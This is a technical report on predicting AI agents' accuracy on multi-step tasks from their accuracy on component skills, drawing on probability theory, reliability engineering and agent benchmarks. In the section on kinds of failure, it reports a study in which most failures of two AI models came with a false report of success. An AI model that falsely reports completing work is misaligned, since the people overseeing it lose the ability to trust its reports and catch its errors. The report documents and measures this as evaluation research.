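# Predicting accuracy on composite tasks from accuracy on their component skills

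## Components, composites and the forecaster's question

Forecasting composite performance means using an AI system's accuracy on the separate parts of a task to estimate how often it will complete the whole task. These forecasts are needed because testers often measure small, separable skills, while users assign whole jobs. For example, an AI assistant may have to find a price in a supplier's email, convert it from euros to dollars and enter the result in an invoice. A tester can score the parts separately with a hundred emails, a hundred conversions and a hundred amounts to type into a form. Each part is a *component*, meaning a step, skill, fact or requirement that a larger task needs and that someone can test alone. The whole job is a *composite task*, meaning a task whose success requires several components together.

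This report often uses five terms from AI research, defined here roughly as in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to do language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. A *prompt* is the input a user gives it. An *agent* is an AI system, such as the invoice assistant, that can use tools and take actions like creating files or sending messages with little human supervision. A *benchmark* is a standardised test for comparing systems. *Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out in intermediate steps before its final answer, which can make the answer more accurate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

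A task similar to the invoice job appears on the automation company Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which scores agents on work in simulated business applications. The agent must mark a €120,000 deal as won and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name. The exchange-rate sheet lists both an outdated rate of 1.10 and the current rate of 1.30, which gives the correct figure of $156,000. The rules on whom to notify are in an email that the prompt does not direct the agent to. An urgent support case, which requires a second notice, is filed under the customer's parent company. The agent passes only if the final records satisfy all six checks.

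No single piece of this looks hard. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) found that even Anthropic's small model Haiku passed 97% of a set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, but it passed only 1.5% of the full tasks. Much stronger systems have appeared since, and in December 2026 the best of them completed 43% of the tasks in human resources and 68% in each of marketing and operations.

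### Too many combinations to test

N skills taken k at a time form N!/(k!(N−k)!) different sets. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) uses this count, called "N choose k". A hundred skills give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75,287,520 sets of five. Zapier lists Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 30 cents a task, so one attempt at every pair would cost about $1,500, and one attempt at every set of five would cost about $22.6 million. Measuring a success rate for each set would cost more, because a single attempt gives only a pass or a fail.

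The order of the skills can also matter. Counting each order separately doubles the number of pairs and multiplies the number of five-skill sets by 120. In one test in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of small language models, success rates on paired skills were 12.5% to 13.6% in one order and 44.0% to 89.8% in the other.

Most of the 75 million sets are probably useless, but nobody can say in advance which ones users will ask for. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that training cannot cover them one by one either. *Skill-Mix* (2023), a test that draws sets of language skills at random, needs only a few hundred runs to estimate average performance reliably. But three hundred sets out of 75 million leave more than 99.999% untested, and someone who cares about one particular set learns only the average result.

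### Chains, sets and mixtures

In a *chain*, each step uses the result of the one before. The agent must find a price before it can convert it, and a wrong price will normally produce a wrong invoice even if the later steps are done correctly. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, write this as f(g(x)), where g acts on the input x and f acts on g's output.

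Other tasks impose a *set of requirements met at once*, where no component needs another's output. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news summary that must use bullet points and stay within 100 words. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) provides a stricter case. It put 70 professional questions about spreadsheets to AI agents and graded each answer on about 11 yes-or-no criteria, all of which an attempt had to meet to pass. One question asked for the codes that mark housebound patients in a clinical data file. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra failed because it listed only three of the eight codes, although those three were correct. The best system, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts.

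Real tasks usually mix these forms. The invoice job is a chain from email to dollar amount, but the invoice is correct only if the customer, date and currency are also right. Wen and colleagues add a form in which a condition determines which branch to follow, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The list of components then depends on an earlier result. They examined 600 instructions from a commercial chat service and found branches and nested mixtures mainly in the professional ones.

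How components are combined can matter more than the components themselves. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B (2023) examples of single operations and then asked for two together. The model capitalised words, swapped words and added one to a number with 99% to 100% accuracy when it did each separately. It succeeded 97% of the time when the two operations applied to different parts of the input, turning "684 cat" into "685 CAT", but only 37% of the time when it had to capitalise two words and also swap them. Examples of the combined operation raised that to 100%, so the model could do both operations together but had lacked the cue to do so. Newer agents show a related pattern in *DocOps* (2026), a document-editing benchmark. Most did fairly well on local edits and on combinations of them, but much worse on workflows in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Those workflows are also long,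 which may explain part of the drop.

### Where one component ends

"Convert the price" can be counted as one step or as four: open the rate sheet, pick the newest row, multiply, and round. Benchmark designers divide tasks at very different levels of detail. The spreadsheet test has about 11 criteria per task, while *Mind the Gap* (2026) divides 200 tasks from an office-software exam into 7,118 gradable criteria, or about 36 per task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) builds 38 composites by chaining simple operations from a set of 53, such as putting a word in capitals or naming a country's currency. It describes the simple tasks only as "plausibly atomic" and does not claim that they are the smallest units of what a model computes.

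An accuracy figure for components therefore means little unless we know how the task was divided. If a system scores 99% on every component, multiplying the scores predicts 97% accuracy on a task with three components and 70% on a task with 36.

A list of a task's components can also leave out the difficult part. Shepard and Salimans wrote a hint sheet for their tasks that told the agent which functions to call and gave clues about the values to enter, but not the values themselves. With the hints, small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Much of the difficulty was evidently in working out what to do and where to look, which a list of the records to change and messages to send would not have included.

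### Isolated and in-context accuracy

*Isolated accuracy* is the success rate on a component tested alone. *In-context accuracy* is the success rate on the same component within the composite task. An agent might convert 98 out of 100 sums correctly when the tester supplies the amount and the rate, but far fewer when it has to search a crowded inbox and then choose the rate from a sheet with outdated rows.

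*When Skills Fail to Compose* tested small models on combinations of separate skills, such as editing the name or the total in a record. The researchers taught each skill by training a short block of extra input, leaving the model itself unchanged. They counted a pair of edits only if the model managed each one alone at least 90% of the time. With both blocks in a single prompt, average accuracy on the pair ranged from 1.1% to 7.6% across three model sizes. The earlier edit appeared in 60% to 72% of outputs, but the later one in only 10% to 30%. When the researchers used two separate calls and fed the first result into the second, accuracy rose to between 99% and 100%. The setting is artificial, and most agents do not acquire skills through trained blocks of input. Still, a skill that was reliable alone could usually fail in combination, depending on how the skills were combined.

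Some testers of agents now routinely measure both conditions. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), a skill is a set of instructions that an agent can load. The method measures how much a skill helps when it is the only one available, and how much it helps when other skills, including decoys, are also available. The difference between the two gains, called the "routing premium", measures how having to choose among skills affects the value of one.

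Isolated accuracy can also be too low, because taking a step out of its job can remove useful information along with the clutter and misleading rows. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) includes a very small trial, with three software bugs and three repetitions each, in which a model tried the stages of a repair separately. The model generally scored worst at writing a test for the repair. The paper's explanation is that a model writing the test in isolation has no record of what the earlier stages found and fixed. Nine runs are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

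### The chain rule

Probability theory links the steps to the whole exactly. The probability that every step succeeds equals the probability that step one succeeds, times the probability that step two succeeds given that step one did, times the probability that step three succeeds given that both earlier steps did, and so on to the end. With S₁ for success on step one, S₂ for success on step two, and a vertical bar for "given":

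P(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

This is the *chain rule* of probability. It holds whenever the events it conditions on can occur, even if the steps are not independent. It also applies to requirements that must be met at the same time, which can be taken in any order.

If each step's accuracy is measured only on the cases where all earlier steps succeeded, the product of these accuracies always equals the accuracy on the whole task. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices and finds the right price in 95. Among those 95 it converts the price correctly in 76, and among those 76 it enters the amount correctly in 57. Then 95/100 × 76/95 × 57/76 = 57/100. The 95s and 76s cancel, leaving the share of invoices on which the agent got all three steps right.

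Forecasts go wrong when they use isolated accuracies in place of these factors. Conversion succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it with the right price, and entry in 75% of the cases that reached it with no earlier error, but only someone who has run the whole job knows those rates. Other forecasters may have only the accuracy of each step in isolation, such as 95%, 98% and 99%. The product of these is 92%, but the true accuracy on the whole job is 57%. Multiplying isolated accuracies, known as the product rule, looks like the chain rule but is valid only under further assumptions.

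The chain rule uses the accuracy of conversion on only the invoices where the agent started from the right price. Even in-context accuracy does not quite match this, because it also includes invoices where the agent converted a wrong price. Running the job does not always supply the missing factors either. AutomationBench checks only the records that an agent leaves behind, so a failed check may not show which step went wrong.

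### Rates, rankings and kinds of failure

A firm deciding whether to let an agent send invoices unattended needs a success rate, which depends heavily on what counts as success. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis' independent version of Zapier's test, Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort setting completed 94% of task objectives. Its score is 79.3% when rule violations count against it. Under Zapier's own strict scoring, where one failed check fails the whole task, the same model at the same setting leads the sales category with 59%.

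A buyer choosing between two systems needs only a ranking, which is easier to predict than exact scores because a forecast that overestimates every system by the same amount still puts them in the right order. But the order may change from one kind of work to another. Gemini 4 Neon leads four of Zapier's six business areas, while its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon leads in support and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human resources. Rankings based on close scores are also unreliable. Garre and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%, on a test with so few tasks that the standard error of either score could be above five points.

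People who have to catch an agent's mistakes need to know how it fails. An agent that enters the wrong amount and reports success may cause much more trouble than one that stops and reports a missing price, which takes somebody a minute to deal with. Shepard and Salimans found that 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved a false report of success. The two models scored almost the same in April 2026, 9.9% and 9.6%, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved.

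Systems with the same average success rate can also differ in how predictable their failures are, a point that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes in general terms. If an invoice agent fails only on emails that quote several prices, a clerk can handle those emails and leave the rest to the agent. But if the agent's failures follow no visible pattern, the clerk has to check every invoice.

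## The product rule and series-system reliability

The product rule predicted a 92% completion rate for an invoice agent that completed 57% of its jobs. The rule follows from four premises, each of which can be false.

### Four premises

Under the *necessity premise*, the composite task succeeds only if every component succeeds. The premise is false if an agent misreads a price but catches the mistake before sending an invoice, or if two errors cancel out. It is also false if a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test gives the right answer after a component has failed.

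The *completeness premise* is that the task succeeds if every listed component does. It is false for a list that includes finding, converting and entering a price but omits choosing the customer, because an agent can do all three correctly and still bill the wrong customer.

Let S₁ to Sₙ stand for success on the components inside the task. Necessity and completeness together make success on the task the same event as success on all of them:

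P(task) = P(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ)

The *independence premise* is that success on one or more components does not change the probability of success on another. The chain rule's factor P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) then simplifies to P(S₃), and the other conditional factors simplify in the same way. Blurry scans that make both the price and the currency hard to read would violate this premise.

Finally, the *transfer premise* is that in-context accuracy equals isolated accuracy. It lets a forecaster replace each P(Sᵢ) with aᵢ, the score from the separate test, and it fails if a crowded inbox makes the step harder than the test did. The four premises together give

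P(task) = P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ) = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

The forecast is too low if only necessity fails, because some tasks succeed despite a failed component, and too high if only completeness fails. Failures of transfer or independence can push it either way, so errors can cancel. Suppose an agent processes invoices in two steps that each score 90% alone, which gives a forecast of 81%. Within the full job, each step's accuracy falls to 81%, but both steps fail on the same difficult invoices, so the agent completes 81% of the jobs. The forecast is exactly right even though transfer and independence both fail, and it may be badly wrong for another pair of steps.

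Forecasters often also assume that every component has the same accuracy p, which makes the product pⁿ for n components. Using the average accuracy as p overestimates the product whenever the components' accuracies differ. With nine components at 99% and one at 50%, the product is 46%, but the average accuracy is 94.1%, and its tenth power is 54%.

### Lusser's law

Engineers call the product rule Lusser's law, after the German aircraft designer Robert Lusser. In *History of Risk Assessment*, Rausand and Haugen (2020) credit the formula to Lusser and Eric Pieruschka and date their work to the Second World War. The special case pⁿ is associated with Pieruschka.

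A popular story about the law's origin is less reliable. As Høyland and Rausand (1994) tell it in *A brief history of reliability*, Wernher von Braun's group was developing the V-1 missile, the first ten all failed, and Lusser, a consulting mathematician, quickly derived the law. But the V-1 was a pilotless aircraft built by the Fieseler company, and Lusser was one of its designers, while von Braun worked on the rival V-2 rocket. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* places Lusser in the V-1 testing programme at Peenemünde and, after the war, at the US Army's Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where he wrote many papers on reliability. Lusser's wartime missile work is therefore well supported, but the claim that he derived the law suddenly as an outside mathematician is not.

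Lusser also used the law to predict that von Braun's plans to reach the Moon and Mars would fail because the spacecraft would have too many parts. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Høyland and Rausand describe the law as valid only "under special assumptions", one of which is that the system has no spares.

### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n systems

The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2002) starts from a *structure function*, a rule that determines whether a system works from which of its parts work. A *series system* works only if all its parts work. The parts need not be physically in a line, so six requirements on one invoice form a series system just as six consecutive steps do. Together, necessity and completeness amount to assuming that a task is a series system.

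A *parallel system* works if at least one part works, and a *k-out-of-n system* works if at least k of its n parts do. With independent parts of reliability p₁ to pₙ, the probability R that the system works is:

- Series: R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- Parallel: R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)
- k-out-of-n, with the same p for every part: R = the sum, for i from k to n, of [n!/(i!(n−i)!)] × pⁱ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

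The chapter's worked example is a stereo with a CD player (0.97), an amplifier (0.99) and two speakers (0.98 each). If the owner needs all four parts, the stereo's reliability is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9222. If one speaker is enough, the two speakers form a parallel system with reliability 1 − 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9996, and the stereo's reliability is then 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.9996 = 0.9599.

The all-or-nothing stereo is less reliable than its weakest part, the CD player. It fails whenever the CD player fails, and sometimes when the CD player works but another part does not. Improving the other three parts can raise the stereo's reliability to at most 0.97, even if the failures are dependent.

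Three computers that vote form a 2-out-of-3 system. If each is right with probability 0.9 and they err independently, the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. A program error shared by all three would remove this benefit. Voting lowers accuracy when each computer is right less than half the time. With a probability of 0.4 each, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

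The same formulas apply to repeated attempts by an AI system. If an agent completes a job 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 97% of the time, which is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. All three succeed 34% of the time.

### Long chains and sudden rises

How long can a chain be before it fails half the time? Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

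n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The chance of completing every step falls to about 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. For small error rates, this chain length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the chain about ten times as long. This assumes that the risk of failure per step, or hazard rate, stays constant along the chain.

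Steady progress on the components can look like a breakthrough on the whole task:

| Accuracy per component | 5 components | 20 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.8% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on the 20-component task barely changes as component accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but it increases from 12% to 82% as component accuracy goes from 90% to 99%.

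Small measurement errors grow in the same way, so a 1% relative error in p becomes a relative error of about n% in the forecast. With 36 components, lowering the shared rate from 99% to 97% cuts the forecast from 70% to 33%. A hundred test items cannot distinguish those two rates well, because the standard error of a 98% score on a hundred items is 1.4 percentage points.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

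In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined *emergent abilities* as those that small language models lack, larger ones have, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

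The product rule makes that jump look smaller. If each answer consists of three equally hard, independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, which gives 22%, 43% and 93%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a general explanation from this arithmetic. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or digits. If p is the probability of getting one token right, the probability of getting every token right in an answer of L tokens is about pᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. So if p rises smoothly as models grow, the all-or-nothing score rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls gradually. They concede in a footnote that tokens do not succeed independently, and they claim only a qualitative match.

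They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. All-or-nothing accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. Improvement was much more gradual when they rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ implies. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image classifiers by requiring several images in a row to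 be classified correctly.

This suggests that a forecaster should predict p first and then raise it to the power L. The tests also need to be large, because a model with 30% accuracy per digit gets a five-digit answer right only about once in 400 attempts and will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei objected that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to jumping a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump rises gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. Real tasks often require many things to go right, and we may not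 know how to divide a task into predictable parts before somebody has solved it, so the completeness premise may be hard to satisfy. The product rule is unusually easy to apply to arithmetic because the parts are the digits of the answer, which anyone can list.

Edit distance is also a poor stand-in for skill. Berti and colleagues point out that answering 2724 instead of 9724 is an error of only one token, although the sum is wrong by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated only weakly with exact-match accuracy. The paper considered another smooth score, but converting it back to accuracy would have been too noisy to be useful even if the score had been forecast perfectly. For multiple-choice tests, the forecaster must also predict the probabilities of the wrong options,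 as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 45%.

A more damaging possibility is that p itself jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked the *loss* of three models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, throughout training. On two collections of exam questions, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The probability they gave to the correct option, a smooth measure, showed the same threshold.

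In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting point. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results split into two groups, depending on whether the model had learned to handle the longer sums. The split remained under a smooth measure, the worst loss on any single token. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, so a single run at each size could show either a jump or a steady climb in performance. A forecaster here needs to predict both the chance that training succeeds and the accuracy if it does.

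*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found jumps at the level of a single token. The study covered ten training runs at each of five model sizes, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The rise coincided with a change in the model's *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Copying the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the gain.

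These experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems, so they provide little evidence about how often p jumps in those systems. But they show that all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that some earlier claims of emergence appeared to be mirages and that language models might still have emergent abilities.

### Multiplicative emergence in image generators

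Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used the same arithmetic in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* but reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained *diffusion models*, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, eight combinations in all. The training images showed only the large red circle and the three combinations that differed from it in one attribute. The models began to draw combinations one change away from the training examples around the 20th pass through the data. The small blue triangle, two changes away, appeared suddenly around the 40th.

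Colour had held the models back, because they could already produce the right shape and size but kept drawing in red, the majority colour. If shape and size are always right and colour is right 5% of the time, the average of the three accuracies is 68% and their product is 5%. Schaeffer and colleagues treated the sharp curve as a result of the scoring method. Okawa and colleagues considered the smooth average misleading, since a small red triangle is not what the user asked for. Both positions are reasonable, because the average measures progress on the component skills and the product measures whether the system can do the whole task.

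Okawa and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence for the product rule than their paper's title suggests, because they defined accuracy as the product of three classifiers' probabilities for shape, colour and size. They did not compare a product forecast with a separate measure of accuracy on the whole image.

Their toy formula concerns learning, not performance. Suppose a task needs n abilities, and a model has a probability q of acquiring each one in any training step. After t steps, the probability that it has all of them is

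P = (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ⁿ

The number of steps needed to reach a chosen probability P* of having all n abilities is ln(1 − P*^(1/n)) / ln(1 − q), rounded up. With q at 5%, a model has an even chance of having one ability after 14 steps, all ten abilities after 53 and all hundred after 97. Going from ten abilities to a hundred therefore takes less than twice as many steps. Once the model has the individual abilities, many combinations of them become available at about the same time. Arora and Goyal developed a related theory of skills in language models, also in 2023.

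For forecasting, this suggests tracking the slowest component instead of the average one. But the formula assumes that a model acquires abilities independently of one another, never forgets them, and can combine them as soon as it has them. Baherwani and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that abilities arrive at random times, since runs that differed only in their starting point learned the same task at different times.

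The other assumptions failed in Okawa and colleagues' own experiments. When the training examples tied attributes together, so that every small shape was blue, the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases it erased what the model had already learned. With photographs of faces, the model again tended to learn combinations further from the training data later, but it produced one new combination before it had mastered its training examples. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying the findings directly to large modern systems.

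Later work has looked for signs of a new ability before it appears in ordinary tests. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), by members of the same group, tested whether a sudden turn in a diffusion model's learning marks an ability that its normal outputs do not yet show. If it does, isolated accuracy measured with ordinary prompts may underestimate the model's skill at a component. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that composites usually, but not always, emerged after their components in language models. It also predicted a composite's accuracy during training from the learning curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. However, the method builds a task's representation only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so it cannot forecast a composite that the model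 has never answered correctly.

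## Dependence between component successes

Dependence between component successes can raise composite accuracy far above the product of the component accuracies. It can also lower composite accuracy below that product, but by much less, especially in short tasks with accurate components.

### Limits under any dependence

Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices in two steps and gets each step right on 90 of them. It completes 90 invoices if both steps fail on the same ten, and 80 if they fail on different ones. No pattern of failures can take the total outside that range. For n components with in-context accuracies p₁ to pₙ, the necessity and completeness premises give

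p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(task) ≤ the lowest of p₁, …, pₙ

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The upper limit holds because the task cannot succeed more often than its weakest component. For the lower limit, component i spoils a share 1 − pᵢ of the items, and the total damage is greatest when no two components spoil the same item.

The product always lies between these limits, but often very close to the lower one:

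| Accuracy per component | Components | Lower limit | Product | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 99% | 69 | 31% | 50.0% | 99% |
| 95% | 5 | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 90% | 2 | 80% | 81.0% | 90% |
| 90% | 5 | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 90% | 10 | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |

If each of n components fails at a small rate e, the product of their accuracies exceeds the lower limit by about n(n − 1)e²/2. This gap is one percentage point for two components at 90% and grows quickly with the number of components. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) correctly notes that, for a chain of 69 steps at 99%, dependence can make the overall accuracy much higher or lower than the product.

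The limits help diagnose a *product shortfall*, which is the product of isolated accuracies minus the observed composite accuracy. For the invoice agent that completed 57% of its jobs, the product was 92.2% and the lower limit was 92%, so dependence can explain at most 0.2 points of the 35-point shortfall. Transfer explains the rest, since the agent converted the price correctly on at most 81 of the 100 invoices, compared with 98% when that skill was tested alone. The paired edits in *When Skills Fail to Compose* are a more extreme case, with average accuracies below 8% despite a lower limit of at least 80%.

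A composite accuracy below the lower limit therefore means that transfer or completeness has failed, and one above the upper limit means that transfer or necessity has failed. These conclusions don't require measuring the dependence. The component scores must be precise, however, because a few points of sampling error in each can move a limit by more than the distance between it and the composite accuracy.

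For two steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact effect of a correlation ρ between their successes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their successes. A perfect correlation gives 90%. The lowest possible correlation, −1/9, means the two steps never fail together and gives 80%. This is one point below the 81% for independent steps, which both fail just 1% of the time. Negative dependence could arise in an agent with a fixed time budget, if careful work on one step leaves too little time for the other.

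### Shared causes of failure

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several parts. TU Berlin's teaching text *System Reliability* gives the examples of a shared power supply, an earthquake and a defective production batch. Similarly, an AI agent might fail at several steps because it opened the wrong customer's file or misread an instruction that governs every later step.

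The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to calculate the effect. It assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to a single shared cause that defeats all the components at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. If each component fails with probability q, the shared cause strikes with probability βq. When it does not strike, each component must succeed with probability (1 − q)/(1 − βq) to keep its overall accuracy at 1 − q. For a task that needs all n components, this gives

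P(task) = (1 − βq) × [(1 − q)/(1 − βq)]ⁿ = (1 − q)ⁿ / (1 − βq)ⁿ⁻¹

The numerator is the product rule's forecast and the denominator is at most 1, so a shared cause can only raise the predicted composite accuracy. With ten components at 90%, composite accuracy is 35% if β is zero, 38% if β is 0.1, 55% if β is 0.5 and 90% if β is 1. Analysts of human error similarly allow for dependence between successive errors, which they grade from zero to complete.

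In a system with backups, shared causes of failure make the whole system more likely to fail. Two backups that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 5.3% of the time if half of each one's failures have a shared cause. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the beta factor, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, to three language models that voted on which hazard statements the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. On substances with two or more statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, while the other two failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. Raising the beta factor from zero to one increased the upper estimate of the voting system's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because their version caps the rate of shared failures at the failure rate of the best model,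 which hardly ever failed.

There was no sign in the votes that the models tended to fail together. If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have both failed in about three runs, and the vote would have been wrong in each of them. It was wrong in only one run. However, this part of the test used only seven substances, and all seven of the middle model's failures were on the same substance.

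A larger comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), found much more overlap. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from the mathematics test MATH-500, whereas a statistical model built from the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen shared failures is a small sample, but the gap suggests that estimating a whole group's behaviour from its pairs is unreliable. The same caution applies to the components of a task, as Lin and colleagues point out, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often more than two steps all succeed.

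### Items that differ in difficulty

Components can also succeed and fail together because some items are harder than others. Suppose half of a firm's invoices are tidy and half are messy. An agent gets every step right on the tidy ones and gets each step right 80% of the time on the messy ones, independently of the other steps. Its average accuracy per step is 90%, so the product rule predicts that it will complete 35% of ten-step jobs. But it completes all the tidy invoices and 11% of the messy ones, or 55% overall.

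The product rule averages accuracy across invoices and then raises that average to the tenth power, when it should raise each invoice's accuracy to the tenth power before averaging. The correct order never gives a lower result, because the tenth-power curve bends upwards, so the easy invoices raise the average at least as much as the hard ones lower it.

The *beta-binomial model* replaces the two groups with a smooth range of difficulty. Each item has its own success probability p, which varies across items according to a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean a/(a + b). On any one item, the components succeed independently, all with that item's p. The probability that all n succeed is

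P(task) = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

If accuracy varies across items according to a Beta(9, 1) distribution, average accuracy is 90%, and the probability of succeeding on all ten components is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × ... × 18/19, which cancels to 9/19, or about 47%. By the chain rule, each factor is the probability of success on one component given success on all the previous ones. The factors increase because each success is evidence that the item is easy.

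The difference depends heavily on the number of components. With two components, accuracy is 81.8%, compared with 81% under independence. With a hundred, it is 8.3%, compared with 0.003%. The difference also depends on how much difficulty varies. Beta(90, 10) has the same 90% average with far less spread, and gives 37% for ten components.

A forecaster could easily miss this dependence. Under Beta(9, 1), the correlation between any two components is 1/(a + b + 1), or about 0.09, which is too weak to detect reliably with a hundred items. A tester can estimate it only by testing several components on the same items. Even then, the beta-binomial model assumes that a hard item is equally hard for every component. A long email might make the price harder to find but the customer easier to identify, which could make the dependence between those two steps negative.

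### Why clustered errors do not lower the forecast

Several texts get the direction of this effect wrong. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) calculate that ten items with 90% accuracy each will all be correct about 35% of the time. They say the true figure can be lower if errors cluster, because one wrong assumption makes everything that depends on it wrong, but can also be higher if one correct step constrains many later ones. According to TU Berlin's text, positively correlated failures make its reliability formulas too optimistic, which is true for parallel systems but not for series systems.

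Freeman and colleagues' own numbers provide a counterexample. Suppose a single wrong assumption makes all ten items wrong in 10% of outputs, and there are no other errors. Each item is still correct 90% of the time, but now 90% of the outputs are entirely correct.

With two components that fail at rates q₁ and q₂, the arithmetic is

P(neither fails) = 1 − q₁ − q₂ + P(both fail)

If the two failure rates stay fixed, every additional joint failure leaves one more item with no failure at all.

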